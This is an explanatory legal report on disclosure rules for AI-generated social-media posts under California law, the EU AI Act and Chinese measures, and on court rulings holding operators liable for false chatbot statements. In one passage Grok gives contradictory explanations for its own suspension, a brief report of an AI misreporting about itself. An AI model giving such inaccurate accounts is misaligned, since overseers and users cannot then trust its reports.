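Disclosure is now a legal requirement for some operators. California passed a law on bots in 2018, and the European Union's rules on AI transparency have applied since 2 August 2026. California's law covers an account only if software runs nearly all of it. The EU's rules apply to each output, so two posts from the same account can be subject to different requirements.

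### California's definition of a bot

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account on which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". It gives no percentage. On the example account, software publishes 96% of the posts without anyone reading them first, and a court would probably consider that substantially all of them.

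The word "actions" gives the operator a possible argument. If staff also like or repost 1,000 posts a month by hand, software performs only 960 of the account's 2,000 actions, or 48%. The definition doesn't specify whether a like counts as much as a post.

The section also defines "person" to include corporations. Under a literal reading, every reply from Acme's software could be the result of a person, Acme, and no company's account would be a bot. A court is unlikely to accept a reading that defeats the law, but the wording does not rule it out.

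Running a bot is legal, and most operators don't have to disclose theirs. The California Legislature's *California § 17941* (2018) prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California only if the operator intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The operator must also aim to encourage a sale or influence a vote. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) summarises these conditions. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable.

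Suppose a generated reply signed "Emma" offers a customer a discount. If the discount doesn't exist and Acme set this up deliberately to sell more phones, it has met every condition for breaking this law. If the discount is real, Acme has misled the customer about who wrote the reply but not about the offer, and has probably not broken the law. A reply that gives the wrong return period by mistake doesn't break it either, because nobody intended to deceive the customer.

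The definition also leaves out accounts with more human posts. If staff write 500 posts a month on an account and a model generates 500 sales replies signed with invented employees' names, the account is probably not a bot under the 2018 law, because people write half of its posts. The 500 replies could still deceive customers as badly as they would on a fully automated account. Other laws against deceptive selling may apply.

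### AB 410 and the law that passed instead

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, a bill to widen the law. It would have required bots to disclose what they were before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked, and not pose as human, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explained that the main worry in 2018 had been bots that deceptively influenced commerce or politics, and that generative AI had since led to many more bots.

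Almost no legislators openly opposed the bill. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records a vote of 77 to 2 in the Assembly in June 2025 and 13 to 0 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill "under submission" on 29 August and never sent it to the full Senate. GovBuddy's *AB 410* (2025) still lists it as awaiting that committee's approval, but the bill died when the 2025–2026 session ended. Its supporters would have to introduce a new one.

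A narrower bill did become law, on 28 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces its text, which covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must clearly disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably mistake it for a human. Neither the operator's intentions nor the share of automated posts on the account matters. For large companies, California now tests the conversation as well as the account.

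The disclosure must appear in the medium where the chatbot talks to the customer, so a notice on Acme's website wouldn't cover its replies on X. X's "Automated" badge may not be conspicuous enough, since a customer can tag Acme and read the answer without opening the profile.

AB 1609 will also lead some accounts to mix chatbot and employee replies more often. Large businesses must let customers ask for a human agent and try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes, or else offer an appointment. This applies on every platform where the business provides customer service, which probably includes X. An employee may then take over a thread that a chatbot began, under the same account name. The law requires the business to disclose the chatbot but not to say when an employee takes over, so it would be sensible for employees to sign their replies.

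Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It is unclear from the text whether each reply is a separate violation. If 100 replies in a month misled Californian customers, Acme could owe up to $995,000 if each reply counted as a violation, or up to $5,000 if they all counted as one. The duties presumably begin on 1 January 2027, a date that appears several times in the text. They probably won't apply to @grok, because the law covers customer service for things people pay for and excludes services with a free option.

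### Providers and deployers in the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) are the main source on how the EU's rules work. They interpret Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

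Article 50 divides the duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, deciding what to use it for and how. On a mixed account, three duties matter:

- The provider must design a system that talks to people so that they learn they are dealing with AI.
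- The provider must mark the system's output in a form that software can read.
- The deployer must label deepfakes and some kinds of published text.

If Acme rents a finished chatbot, the supplier is the provider and Acme is the deployer. If Acme builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name, Acme has both roles, as xAI does with Grok. Employees who run the account for Acme are not deployers. If X only hosts the posts, it is neither a provider nor a deployer of Acme's chatbot.

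Companies outside the EU have these duties too if people in the EU use the output, although deployers are exempt when that use is unforeseeable and outside their control. A company that answers customers publicly on X could hardly argue that it never expected European readers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

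### The provider's duty on replies

The first duty covers any AI system that exchanges messages directly with people, even if the exchange is only one question and one answer. The European Commission lists "AI bots on social networks" among its examples, so the duty covers the 960 unreviewed replies on the example account. It doesn't cover simple rule-based replies, such as an out-of-office message.

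Paragraph 30 of the guidelines comes close to describing a mixed account. When a service blends generated responses with human-curated content, people must learn which "specific outputs in the interaction" came from AI. Outputs that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the customer's main contact are exempt. Being able to step in isn't enough, so all 960 monthly replies still need a notice if an employee only watches them go out and can stop one, but none does if an employee reads and sends each one. At five minutes a reply, that would take 80 hours a month, about half of a full-time job, so few operators will do it just to avoid a notice.

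A general notice isn't enough either. Paragraph 38 rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, marks that only software can read, vague words such as "assistant", and broad statements such as "Services on this website use AI". The profile line "Some posts here are AI-generated" would be true of the example account but would probably fail because it is also too broad. X's "Automated" badge has a different weakness, because it could equally describe a program that posts headlines without AI.

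The Commission thinks one prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough, with reminders where the risk is greater, as in health advice or complaints handling. But on a public account, the software can't easily tell who has already seen a notice, so it is simpler to put one in every reply. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever somebody asks. AB 410 would have created the same rule in California.

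Providers can omit the notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission would allow this exception only where there is "almost no doubt", and not for systems open to a general public that includes children and other vulnerable people. On that reading, xAI needs a notice. xAI could argue that anyone who tags @grok knows it is a chatbot. That argument is persuasive for most users, and a court might be more willing than the Commission to treat the name as enough.

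Under paragraph 31, AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must disclose both that they are artificial and whom they act for. A bot that only answers questions may not be an agent, but one that changes a booking or issues a refund probably is. Acme can satisfy both requirements in 50 characters:

> AI-generated reply for Acme, not checked by staff.

This is better than the line suggested earlier, "Automatic reply, not checked by staff", which doesn't mention AI and so would need X's "Made with AI" label beside it.

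The division of roles leaves a gap. Suppose Acme rents a chatbot and deletes the supplier's notice because the replies sound friendlier without it. The duty to include the notice belongs to the supplier, but Acme controls what customers see. The Commission writes that a company becomes a provider if it modifies a system, for example with new training data, and then runs it under its own name. It doesn't explain whether deleting a one-line notice is enough of a modification.

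The separate duty to mark output so that software can detect it applies to text as well as pictures, but readers of a post gain little from it directly because they would have to run the text through a detection tool. The Commission therefore doesn't let a hidden mark replace either the notice on a chatbot's replies or the deployer's visible label.

### The deployer's duty on published text

The deployer's duty covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest, whether or not it is a reply. Paragraph 131 treats text as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people could read it, so a reply on X with only 20 views would count as published. The text must also convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that deserves public debate or scrutiny, such as politics, public services, health or consumer safety.

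Most customer service replies fall outside this rule. A reply about a delivery date matters only to the customer who asked, and advertisements and product descriptions are exempt unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety. A reply about whether a recalled heater is safe to use probably needs a label. So does a storm warning that a weather institute generates with AI and posts on social media, which is one of the Commission's examples, unless the institute meets the conditions for the review exception.

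The guidelines exclude a chatbot's news summary if only the person who asked for it can see it. Grok's replies on X are visible to everyone, and people often ask it about the news, which suggests that many of its replies need labels. xAI could argue that each answer is meant for one user, not the public, or that the user is the one deploying Grok, for a personal purpose that the AI Act exempts. The second argument is weaker because xAI decided to run the account and controls how it works, but the guidelines don't discuss public replies of this kind.

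Where the duty applies, paragraph 143 requires disclosure for "each output", to each person, by the time that person first sees it. This is the clearest difference from California's 2018 law. Each post therefore needs its own label, regardless of any account-wide percentage or label on the profile.

### The review exception

A deployer may leave the label off public-interest text if it meets two conditions. People must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The loose wording of the Commission's guidance on its labelling icons could suggest that one condition is enough, but paragraph 133 of the guidelines explicitly requires both.

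Review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling, approving a draft after a quick look, or having a second AI system review it is not enough. An employee who approves all 30 drafts on the example account in ten minutes, an average of 20 seconds each, would not qualify.

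Under paragraph 136, a substantive change by AI after the human sign-off cancels the exception. Suppose an employee approves a recall notice, and a scheduling tool then uses a model to shorten it to 280 characters, dropping the sentence about which heaters are affected. Acme would have to label the shortened notice or have someone check it again.

A company, an editorial board or an individual can hold editorial responsibility, which covers both the review and the publication. Under paragraph 138, the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, and can appear in a website's terms and conditions. Other laws determine whether the operator is liable for a false statement on its account.

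Providers don't have to add machine-readable marks to machine translations, because the Commission treats translation as a minor change. But the Commission lists AI-supported translations that a person has reviewed among the texts that qualify for the review exception, which suggests that unreviewed ones could need a label. If staff write an outage notice in English and a model translates it into five languages, the safest course is to have someone who reads the language check each translation.

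### What the code of practice adds

The law requires a label but doesn't prescribe its wording. For guidance on this, operators can use a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Deployers that sign it commit to using the EU's new "AI" icon or an equivalent label, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

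Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's guidance, describes three versions of the icon: a basic one, one for fully generated content, and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. The 960 replies fit the fully generated version, since nobody contributed anything beyond a prompt. A staff statement that a model had rewritten would fit the partly modified version. No version covers a model's draft that an employee has edited, so the operator would need the basic icon and explanatory text. In the Commission's user tests, adding a text label improved the basic icon's performance.

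An earlier draft of the code had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-assisted content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft code practice marking and labelling AI-generated content* reported that the drafters had removed that distinction completely. The third icon partly restores it, but only for operators who choose to use the icon.

The label must be noticeable when a person first sees the text and must stay visible when people reshare or download it. A post on X can't hold an icon inside its text, so in practice the label would be a few written words. These words also stay with the text if somebody copies it into another post, whereas X's "Made with AI" label may not. The guidelines let deployers rely on a large platform's own labelling tools for deepfakes, but don't explicitly extend this to text.

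Signatories to the code also commit to having suitable policies for human review and editorial responsibility (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code encourages staff training and a process for handling missing or incorrect labels (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). On the example account, such a process might catch some of the replies that a software fault had left unlabelled.

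The Commission found on 8 July that the code adequately covers the relevant duties, according to Morais Leitão's *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Signing gives operators a recognised way to show that they comply, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that it isn't a safe harbour. Authorities can still investigate whether a signatory does what it promised.

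Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The guidelines limit this extra time to marking, although the European Commission's earlier web page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes it as if it also covered deployers' labels. Notices on chatbots and labels on text were therefore due from 2 August. A public-interest text that a model generated in July but the operator published in September also needs a label.

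### The example account under both laws

The table applies the rules to Acme, assuming it has customers in California and the EU and is large enough for AB 1609 to cover it.

| Kind of post | California's 2018 law | California's AB 1609 | EU notice of interaction (provider) | EU label on text (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 unreviewed replies | Disclosure only if Acme means to deceive people to make a sale or influence a vote. **Uncertain:** whether 96% is "substantially all" | Disclosure if customers would otherwise be misled. **Uncertain:** whether a profile badge is enough | Notice in the replies. **Uncertain:** who is responsible if Acme deletes a supplier's notice | Label on replies about matters of public interest. **Uncertain:** which replies those are |
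| 30 approved drafts | The same test, because they are on the same account. **Uncertain:** whether they are "the result of a person" | None, since an announcement isn't a chatbot conversation | None, since staff review and send them | Label on public-interest drafts unless both conditions of the exception are met. **Uncertain:** how much checking is enough |
| 10 staff statements | None in practice, since there is no artificial identity to hide | None | None | None if staff wrote them without AI. **Uncertain:** unreviewed translations |

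Acme could avoid most of these uncertainties by putting the 50-character notice in all 960 replies. That would disclose the bot in California, whatever a court decided about the percentage, and Acme wouldn't need to work out which replies were about matters of public interest for the EU test. The 30 drafts are harder because the answer depends on how carefully an employee read each one, which readers and regulators can't see in the post. A record of who checked each draft, what they checked and what they changed would give Acme some evidence of that review.

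Moving the bot to its own account would settle the percentage of automated posts for California's test, because software would publish every post on that account. The move would make less difference in the EU, where the replies would still need the same notice and the drafts would still need the same review.

### China's labelling measures

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require more of platforms than the EU's Article 50, under which a platform that only hosts Acme's posts has no duty to label them. In China, services that generate content must add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and users who post generated content must declare it. Platforms then check for the hidden label. They mark the post as AI-generated if they find one, as possibly AI-generated if they find none but the user has declared AI, and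 as suspected AI-generated if they detect only other traces of AI. The Chinese measures have no counterpart to the EU's review exception, so Acme would apparently have to declare its 30 approved drafts however carefully staff had checked them.

### What the review exception hides and what it secures

One objection to the exception is that it lets operators hide AI authorship from readers who want to know about it. Suppose the 30 approved drafts on the example account all dealt with matters of public interest and staff reviewed them properly. Neither they nor the ten staff statements would need a label, so a reader who assumed people wrote all 40 posts would be wrong about 30. The experiments on disclosure suggest that many readers would mind. Students at Vanderbilt objected to how the condolence email was written even though two administrators had signed it.

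One argument for the exception is that the owner of a heater can't learn from an "AI-generated" label on a recall notice whether anyone checked the model number. The exception requires someone to check the facts and someone to take legal responsibility. It also gives operators a reason to check drafts. Since a label tends to reduce trust, an operator that could never remove it would gain less by paying an employee to spend half an hour checking a draft.

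That defence depends on a real review and a responsible party whom readers can find. Nothing on an exempt post shows that anyone reviewed it, so a carefully checked draft looks the same as one that the operator illegally left unlabelled. The contact details need not name an individual, and they can sit in a website's terms and conditions, which the Commission considers too obscure a place for the AI notice itself. Learning which company is responsible would help readers of an anonymous news site, but readers of @Acme already know that the company is Acme, so the exception gives them little beyond the review.

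The exception is still reasonable for a recall notice, because accuracy matters far more to the reader than who wrote it, but it is poorly suited to an apology. After a data leak, Acme could use a model to write several paragraphs of regret, ask a lawyer to check the facts, and publish the result under the company's name without a label. The review would make the apology accurate, but customers would credit Acme with words that a model wrote. The exception doesn't distinguish between the two posts. An operator can still add the 23-word notice for approved drafts, but EU law doesn't require it.

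## Campact v. xAI: who answers for what the account says

Labelling rules don't settle who is liable when a post is false. The Hamburg Regional Court considered that question in a case about @grok in September 2025, after Campact, a German association that runs political campaigns, asked it to stop xAI from repeating a false claim about Campact's funding. The court held that xAI is responsible for the model's replies as its own statements. xAI is therefore liable for a false reply, but the ruling doesn't make every reply evidence of what xAI knows or a promise of what it will do.

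### The reply and the order

On 6 August 2025 @grok answered a user in German with a list of five institutions that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. Four were environmental or energy organisations. The fifth was Campact, which according to the reply got a high share of its money from the federal government. The reply cited "Tagesschau", a television news programme, and "Bundestag reports". Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Private donors finance it, according to *LG Hamburg*, heise online's news report on the case ("LG" stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court).

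On 23 September, LG Hamburg (2025) issued a preliminary injunction (324 O 461/25) that forbade xAI to make or spread the claim and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention. A preliminary injunction stops a probable violation until a court can examine the dispute fully. The judges held no hearing, partly because the reply was still online almost seven weeks after it appeared, but xAI was given a chance to respond. They took jurisdiction because the reply was in German, appeared below a German post and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells points out in *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* that the court did not rely on the general availability of X and Grok in Germany.

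### Four paragraphs of reasoning

In paragraph 4 the court concluded that an average reader of the reply would think Campact received state money. That is a claim of fact, and because it damaged Campact's reputation in this context, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as "procedurally untrue", meaning false for the purposes of these proceedings. The legal database that published the order added a summary, labelled as AI-generated, which omits this distinction and states that the court found the claim untrue.

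The court said in paragraph 5 that AI authorship does not make the claim lawful, and explained in paragraph 6 why readers would still take it as fact. It saw no reason to think that people on X discount the account's posts because a model writes them, and thought they would give the posts particular weight because the model's own output describes its answers as based on facts. The court cited no evidence about readers. The experiments on labelled text suggest that most people still believe a text when they know AI wrote it, though not that they trust AI more than human writers. That is enough to support the court's conclusion.

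Under paragraph 7, xAI is responsible for the generated statements because it operates the account and has "in any case" made them its own by presenting them there. German lawyers call this adoption *Zu-eigen-Machen*. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, normally asks whether a reasonable user would think that a site's operator had visibly taken responsibility for the content, and it advises caution before finding that the operator has. The Hamburg court didn't work through that test. xAI could have argued that readers see the replies as Grok's opinions and don't imagine that the company endorses each one.

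The reasoning in paragraph 7 does not depend on who composed, prompted or approved a post. Applied to the example account, it would make Acme answerable for all 1,000 posts a month, even if 990 of them carried a "Made with AI" label.

### What happened after the order

heise online reported that xAI could challenge the order and that the main proceedings were still pending. It added that only a judgment in those proceedings could set a precedent. Both the database and Hogan Lovells list the order's finality as unknown.

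Reports in March 2026 that a Hamburg court had held chatbot operators liable probably concern the same order. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents, describes a false reply by Grok about a German association's government funding. The entry doesn't name the association or give a case number, but nothing in it suggests a second ruling.

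### Other courts on chatbots and search summaries

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal had already held a company responsible for what its chatbot said. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

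The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in western Germany, gave much fuller reasons on 12 May 2026. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had said that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had the qualification. When the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, Aesthetify argued that the model worked autonomously, that no person had decided on the answers and that the training material contained no such claim.

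The court replied that Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and could control it. After the association complained, the company had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist), and had a filter added to keep the word out of its answers. The court took the ease of this fix as proof that the company could control the chatbot, and considered it irrelevant that nobody can trace how the model produces a particular answer. The judges also treated statements by "social bots" as their operators' own commercial acts, so the reasoning would extend to Acme's replies on X.

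DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early signs that judges will hold chatbots' statements to the same standards as any other text on a company's website. The Hamm judgment wasn't final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

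Two weeks after Hamm, a Munich court ruled on the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results (LG München I, 2026). People who searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" got a summary that began "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The model had connected the publisher with other companies, although none of the linked pages did so. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, but the court said the summary was Google's own statement. It also said that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the claim.

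Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026) reports that the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich court on 24 September 2026, in a case where Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a hospital doctor. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* sees the German courts converging, and includes a Frankfurt decision of September 2025 about an AI summary that misdescribed an operation. But heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reported that the doctors who sued in Frankfurt lost, so that decision supports liability for AI output only in principle.

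### Whether a warning protects the operator

A court in the US state of Georgia gave warnings more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company and the chatbot had warned Riehl about errors, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl soon learned it was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence and could not recover damages, so OpenAI might have won without the warnings.

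The German courts were less receptive. Google labelled its summary "Overview with AI" and told the Munich judges that users know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared those users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and a summary that seems complete gives readers little reason to check the links. The Hamm court said that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it thought customers distrusted the answers.

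Much of the difference comes from the setting. Riehl was using a private chat and had seen the warnings, while anyone could read the reply about Campact. X's help page warns that Grok can be wrong, but someone reading a thread may never open it. If each of Acme's replies ended with "AI-generated reply for Acme, not checked by staff", every reader would see a warning, as Riehl did.

It is uncertain whether that would help Acme in Germany. The Munich judges noted that nothing in the summary itself indicated that its content might be unreliable, so a court might treat an operator differently if its text included such a warning. Becker and Hill (2026), in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*, expect search companies to try adding such warnings.

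The rulings also differ in what the claimant wanted and how much weight other courts are likely to give them:

| Ruling | Where the text appeared | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, February 2024 | Company website | Damages | Tribunal for small claims, doesn't bind other courts |
| Walters, May 2025 | Private chat | Claim for damages failed | State trial court |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Public reply on X | Injunction | Preliminary |
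| Hamm, May 2026 | Company website | Injunction and €260 in costs | Higher regional court, appeal allowed |
| Munich, May 2026 | Search summary | Injunction on most points | Preliminary, and Google said it would appeal |
| Aachen, September 2026 | AI search answer | Injunction | Preliminary |

### Fault and intent

A German court can order a company to stop making a false claim whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Munich judges explained that such an injunction does not require fault. Courts also interpret a statement as an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand it, regardless of what its author intended. An operator therefore cannot avoid an injunction by arguing that a model has no intentions.

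Fault matters more when a company faces fines or damages. The Hamm court threatened Aesthetify with fines only for a culpable breach of its order. If the chatbot repeated the claim in words that the filter missed, a court would have to decide whether the company had taken enough care. German law also generally requires intent or negligence before a company must pay damages for a false claim.

Knowing who wrote the post helps here. Suppose @Acme wrongly says that a competitor's heater has caught fire. If an employee wrote the post, the competitor can ask what they had read and why it seemed reliable. If an employee approved a draft, the competitor can ask what they checked. But if the software posted a reply that nobody at Acme reviewed, any negligence must lie in how the company set up or supervised the software. The tribunal in Moffatt's case found this kind of negligence because Air Canada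 hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

Under American defamation law, public figures must also prove that the defendant knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. This is hard to prove when no person saw the claim before publication, so an operator has some reason not to review posts in advance. A complaint removes much of the advantage of not looking, because the operator then knows about the claim. In Aachen, the doctor notified Google twice, Google declined to act, and the court counted this against the company.

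### Whether a post is an admission

Under the Hamburg reasoning, xAI would be liable if a generated apology falsely accused someone of a crime. That liability would not make the apology proof that xAI had found a fault in its own safeguards. Liability for a post concerns the harm its words do to others. An admission is used as evidence that something happened, on the assumption that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true. That assumption fails for a model that has no information about what happened and will write whatever a user requests.

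None of the six rulings decides whether a chatbot's reply can serve as an admission by its operator. The Hamm case, though, involved both chatbot-written and human-written text. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the violation. In a letter to the consumer association, Aesthetify conceded that those answers were wrong and called them a "regrettable technical oversight". If the chatbot had generated the same phrase in reply to an angry customer, it would have been much weaker evidence of what the company accepted.

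American rules of evidence support the same conclusion, though they don't mention AI. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets one side in a lawsuit use the other's own statements against it, including those that employees make about their work and those that the other side has adopted. But the rule defines a statement as something a person asserts, and an unreviewed AI reply is hard to fit into that definition. An approved draft fits better, since an employee read it and chose to publish it. In German civil procedure, a formal admission has to be made in the proceedings, so a post on X could only be one piece of evidence for the judge to weigh.

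The Hamburg order is too narrow to show that xAI had already adopted every reply, though a lawyer might argue that it does, because the court held that xAI made the replies its own by presenting them on the account. The court was protecting Campact from a false claim and did not examine what xAI believed. If presentation alone were enough to make an admission, xAI would have admitted a failure in one letter in January 2026 and defiantly refused to apologise for it in another.

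### Whether a post commits the company

A reply that promises one customer a refund is the kind of post most likely to bind an operator. The tribunal awarded Moffatt money as compensation for relying on wrong information, but it didn't treat the chatbot's answer as a contract. If a customer has already bought a heater when a reply from @Acme promises €80 back, the customer hasn't spent anything because of the reply. Compensation for relying on it might therefore be nothing, while a binding promise would be worth €80.

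In a commentary on the Hamm judgment in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), Marian Klingebiel, a lawyer at Unverzagt, writes that incorrect statements about prices or delivery can create contractual obligations. This view is not part of the ruling. It has some support in a 2012 Federal Court of Justice decision about an airline's booking system, which held that a declaration sent by computer comes from the company using the computer. But that system followed fixed rules, and customers couldn't prompt it to offer a lower price. The Hamm court expressly left open whether an operator is responsible for wrong answers that a user provokes with slanted questions. If someone coaxes Acme's chatbot into offering a heater for €1, Acme can argue that the customer knew the offer wasn't serious.

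Public statements about what a company is doing are harder to enforce. An example is the January 2026 reply that xAI was "urgently fixing" lapses in its safeguards. None of the six rulings requires a company to carry out a plan like this. If such a statement were untrue and persuaded people to buy something, it could still be misleading advertising, and under the Hamm reasoning the operator would be liable whether staff or a model had written it. A court could then forbid the company to repeat the claim, but that order would not require it to fix the product.

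Under German law, a company that wants to avoid an injunction normally has to sign a declaration that it will not repeat the violation and will pay a penalty if it does. Aesthetify had switched off its chatbot, repaired it and admitted the mistake, but it lost in Hamm because it never signed. After the Hamburg order, a journalist at heise online asked Grok about the case, and it answered that it would "adjust my responses accordingly". This reads like an assurance from xAI, but it would hardly have satisfied Campact, given that Aesthetify's repairs weren't enough in Hamm.

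### Who has to explain a post

None of these rulings required a particular employee to explain how a false answer came about. xAI could stay silent in Hamburg, but the court treated the claim as false as a result. An operator that wants to defend a post therefore has to find someone who can produce evidence for it. The author of a staff statement can usually say where a fact came from. To find evidence for the reply about Campact, xAI would have had to start from "Tagesschau" and "Bundestag reports", unless its software had recorded which pages the model used.

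The Aachen judges thought Google could have found the error by asking its own AI about the doctor's objections. That may work for checking a claim against public sources. When heise online asked Grok whether taxes funded Campact, Grok correctly answered that they did not. But asking an AI is a poor way to find out why an account published something. Grok, for example, gave contradictory explanations for its own suspension in August 2025. Someone at the company has to look at the software's records and instructions to find the reason.

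Courts can put pressure on a company's managers even when they had nothing to do with the text. The Munich and Hamm judges threatened the companies' management with detention. Vetrugno argues that directors need to control the system that generates the outputs but don't need to understand every one. At Acme, the managing director could therefore face the court's penalty for a draft that a press officer approved. The rulings let the company decide which employee investigates a complaint and replies to the person who made it. Whoever holds editorial responsibility under Article 50 would be a sensible choice, though that responsibility covers only some of the posts.

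Pfitzer advises companies with chatbots to set up a working process for checking and deleting false statements. This should be easier on X than in a search engine. LG Berlin II (2026) noted in a separate case about Google that the AI generates a new answer to each search, so nobody can reliably call up the same text again. A reply on X has its own address, which the Hamburg court cited in its order. An employee can find and delete the reply, but somebody also has to change the instructions or filters so that the model doesn't repeat the claim to the next person who asks.
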